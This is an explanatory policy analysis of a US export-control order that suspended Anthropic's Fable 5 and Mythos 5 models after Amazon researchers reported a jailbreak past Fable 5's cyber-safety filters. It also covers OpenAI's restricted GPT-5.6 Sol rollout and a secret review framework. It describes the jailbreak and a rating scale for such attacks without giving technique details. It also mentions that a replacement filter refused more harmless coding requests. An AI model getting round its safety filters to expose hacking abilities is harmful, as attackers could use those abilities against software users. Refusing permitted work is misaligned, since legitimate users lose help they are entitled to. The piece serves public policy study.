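Lawyers doubted that using a hosted model is an export. The weights stay on American servers, and a foreign customer receives only answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

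The government can respond that, under the "deemed export" rule, teaching a foreigner about a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even within the United States. Reddie explains that a model's answers could also count as controlled knowledge, but whether the law supports this is still in dispute.

The military-intelligence rule is also a problem because it covers particular countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that Lutnick used the rule against all foreign nationals, and notes that he did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

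Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the United States with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. The legal-technology company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. That ended the practical problem but did not settle whether the department may control remote access, so a later secretary could try the same theory again.

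### The case for acting that evening

Officials could rely on Anthropic's own account of the underlying model's danger. The company had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's filters were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public, and a reputable company had just reported a way past them.

Nobody in government could be sure on the Friday evening how far the method reached. Testing it thoroughly would take days, during which anyone who knew it could use it. On this view, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's reasoning persuasive, since the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Anthropic could reverse the suspension within a day, which would not be possible with a break-in at a power company.

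Foreign intelligence services are also the attackers best able to exploit a partial jailbreak, because they have skilled staff and time to develop it. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the government had some factual basis in the public record for this fear.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order under questioning from Representative Pramila Jayapal. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department.

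In an essay published that month, before the order, Amodei had also asked for something like this power. He wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment shows to pose unacceptable risks, including cybersecurity risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the government arguably did what he proposed, with Amazon's researchers as the outside assessors. But Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

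### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic's main argument was about marginal risk. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws Fable 5 had found. It also reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of those flaws. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other available models.

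Anthropic chose these tests, which show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not that the same method would fail on harder ones. Anthropic replies that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a safety margin, and never to the dangerous abilities beyond that margin. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the public has no other source for this. A published summary of CAISI's tests would do more to settle the dispute than further argument, especially since Kessler also cited CAISI in defending the order.

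On the day of the order, Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model for such a finding would stop every developer from releasing anything, because no safeguard in the industry can resist every jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

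After the models returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much a technique adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique that adds nothing rates zero, regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no tool could find it, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would presumably also rate zero on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic wrote the scale after the event, so that result is not persuasive by itself, but measuring danger against existing tools is the right approach.

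### Aim and suitability

Keeping hacking tools from foreign military intelligence is a legitimate aim under any version of the proportionality test. But Lutnick's stated aim did not match the event that prompted his letter. According to Gizmodo, the letter mentioned neither cybersecurity nor the jailbreak. This mismatch suggests another motive, possibly the administration's open conflict with Anthropic since February over military use of its models. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out.

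The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the February measures retaliatory, but its ruling did not cover the June order, which a different department issued for a different reason. The government restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later, which counts against the idea that it acted only out of hostility to Anthropic.

The order probably passes the suitability step, because officials could reasonably believe it would help. But a rule based on nationality is a poor match for the danger. It covered a Canadian accountant, for example, but not an American who sold access to a foreign intelligence service. Foreign spies lost all access to the models only because Anthropic, unable to carry out the order as written, shut everyone out.

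### Which milder measures were available?

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had invited Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily before ordering it to act, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Several milder measures were at least conceivable.

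| Measure | What honest users would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported technique | Some help with ordinary coding | Takes time to build, and a variant might still work |
| Send all requests to find software flaws to a weaker model | Fable 5's help with security work | Relies on filters, which the jailbreak had just got past |
| Require licences only for the countries the regulation covers | Access for people in those countries | Easy to evade with an account elsewhere |
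| Leave Mythos 5 with vetted partners | Nothing | A partner's foreign staff could misuse it |
| Stop everything for three days, then decide again | Three days' use | May be too short to finish the tests |

The government eventually used two of these measures. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 before he lifted the other controls. He could have exempted them from the start, since a way past Fable 5's filters was no reason to take Mythos 5 from partners who already had it with fewer safeguards.

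Whether a wider filter would have been enough on the first night depends on the size of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown cost users $5 million a day and stopped all the harm, while a filter on all security work would have cost $500,000 a day and stopped 80% of it. If a jailbreak with full Mythos abilities would cause $1 billion of harm a day, and officials on Friday put the chance of this at 10%, the expected harm is $100 million a day. Compared with doing nothing, the shutdown then has a net benefit of $95 million a day, and the filter $79.5 million.

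If tests then cut the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to $10 million a day. The shutdown is then worth $5 million a day and the filter, the milder measure, is better at $7.5 million. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had already reviewed a demonstration and compared it with other public models. Government testers could probably have repeated that comparison over the weekend.

The order was therefore defensible as an emergency stop for a few days. It was not necessary for 18 days, unless the government had evidence it has not made public. It had no end date and no published condition for lifting it. An order set to expire the following Monday, unless officials could show that the jailbreak unlocked something new, would have given the same protection on Friday night.

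### What did the shutdown cost?

The direct loss was modest for most customers. They had used Fable 5 for only three days and could return to Opus 4.8, so few could have come to depend on it, although Legion says it did. Defenders using Mythos 5 lost more because they had no equal substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes how the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities.

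The order also covered some of Anthropic's own engineers, including some who might have been repairing the fault. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say that such a ban locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or lawful residents, whom the rule does not cover. But losing even a few specialists matters when a filter must be fixed quickly.

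Graylin and Rosenwasser are more worried about trust. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run without regard to borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this and similar announcements in Brazil and Japan as responses to Washington. Z.AI cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order affected only how it was marketed. Still, if enough foreign customers switch to downloaded models as a hedge, the order will have left American companies unable to monitor their use, which works against its aim.

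### The quieter limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

The government took a milder approach with OpenAI. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, to only a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model to only Trump-approved customers*, report that the administration had asked for the limit. OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers, and the government commented on them.

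OpenAI said the model had not reached the company's threshold for critical cyber danger. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not built a working one. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff were in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to everyone in July.

This limit burdened people much less than the Anthropic order did. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, the testing had an obvious purpose, and the restriction ended soon after the tests. Amazon's finding came after Fable 5's release, so the government could not have handled that case in exactly the same way. But it could have asked Anthropic to pause, and the company was already cooperating with the same officials.

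Officials maintain that OpenAI's restriction was voluntary. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios. But OpenAI might not have seen the request as voluntary, since its rival had just been threatened with criminal penalties. OpenAI agreed to the limit but wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers".

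He objects to how customers were chosen, not to the tests. Customers left off the list had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calls the result an informal licensing regime. A short safety test can justify delaying access for everyone, but officials need a further reason to give one bank access before another.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

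Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an order meant to handle such cases by agreement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

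The White House official cited this order as proof that companies need no permission. But it provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, which does not affect any power that another law may give. Lutnick used export law, so his licence requirement did not contradict the order's wording, though it plainly went against its spirit.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. People briefed on its contents told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

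Excluding open models from the voluntary American review spares their developers the delay, and the review would not have bound Z.AI anyway. But a month's review is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall or repair them after release the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the exclusion could become harder to defend if open models approached closed ones in cyber ability, as GLM-5.3 soon did.

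Secrecy makes even the review of closed models hard to judge. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source laboratories fear rules that favour the largest firms. A company that did not attend cannot tell whether its model is covered or what would make its customers "trusted".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the text, the participants, the legal basis and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified thresholds, whose disclosure could help a developer or an adversary stay just below them. The organisation also sought a preliminary injunction, because each new model goes through the review before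 the public can learn the rules.

The government reportedly said it withheld the rest because unclassified documents do not have to be made public. That is true of most documents, but these rules influence who may use the strongest models and when. The complaint contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks of the break-in, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and outside evaluators had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did.
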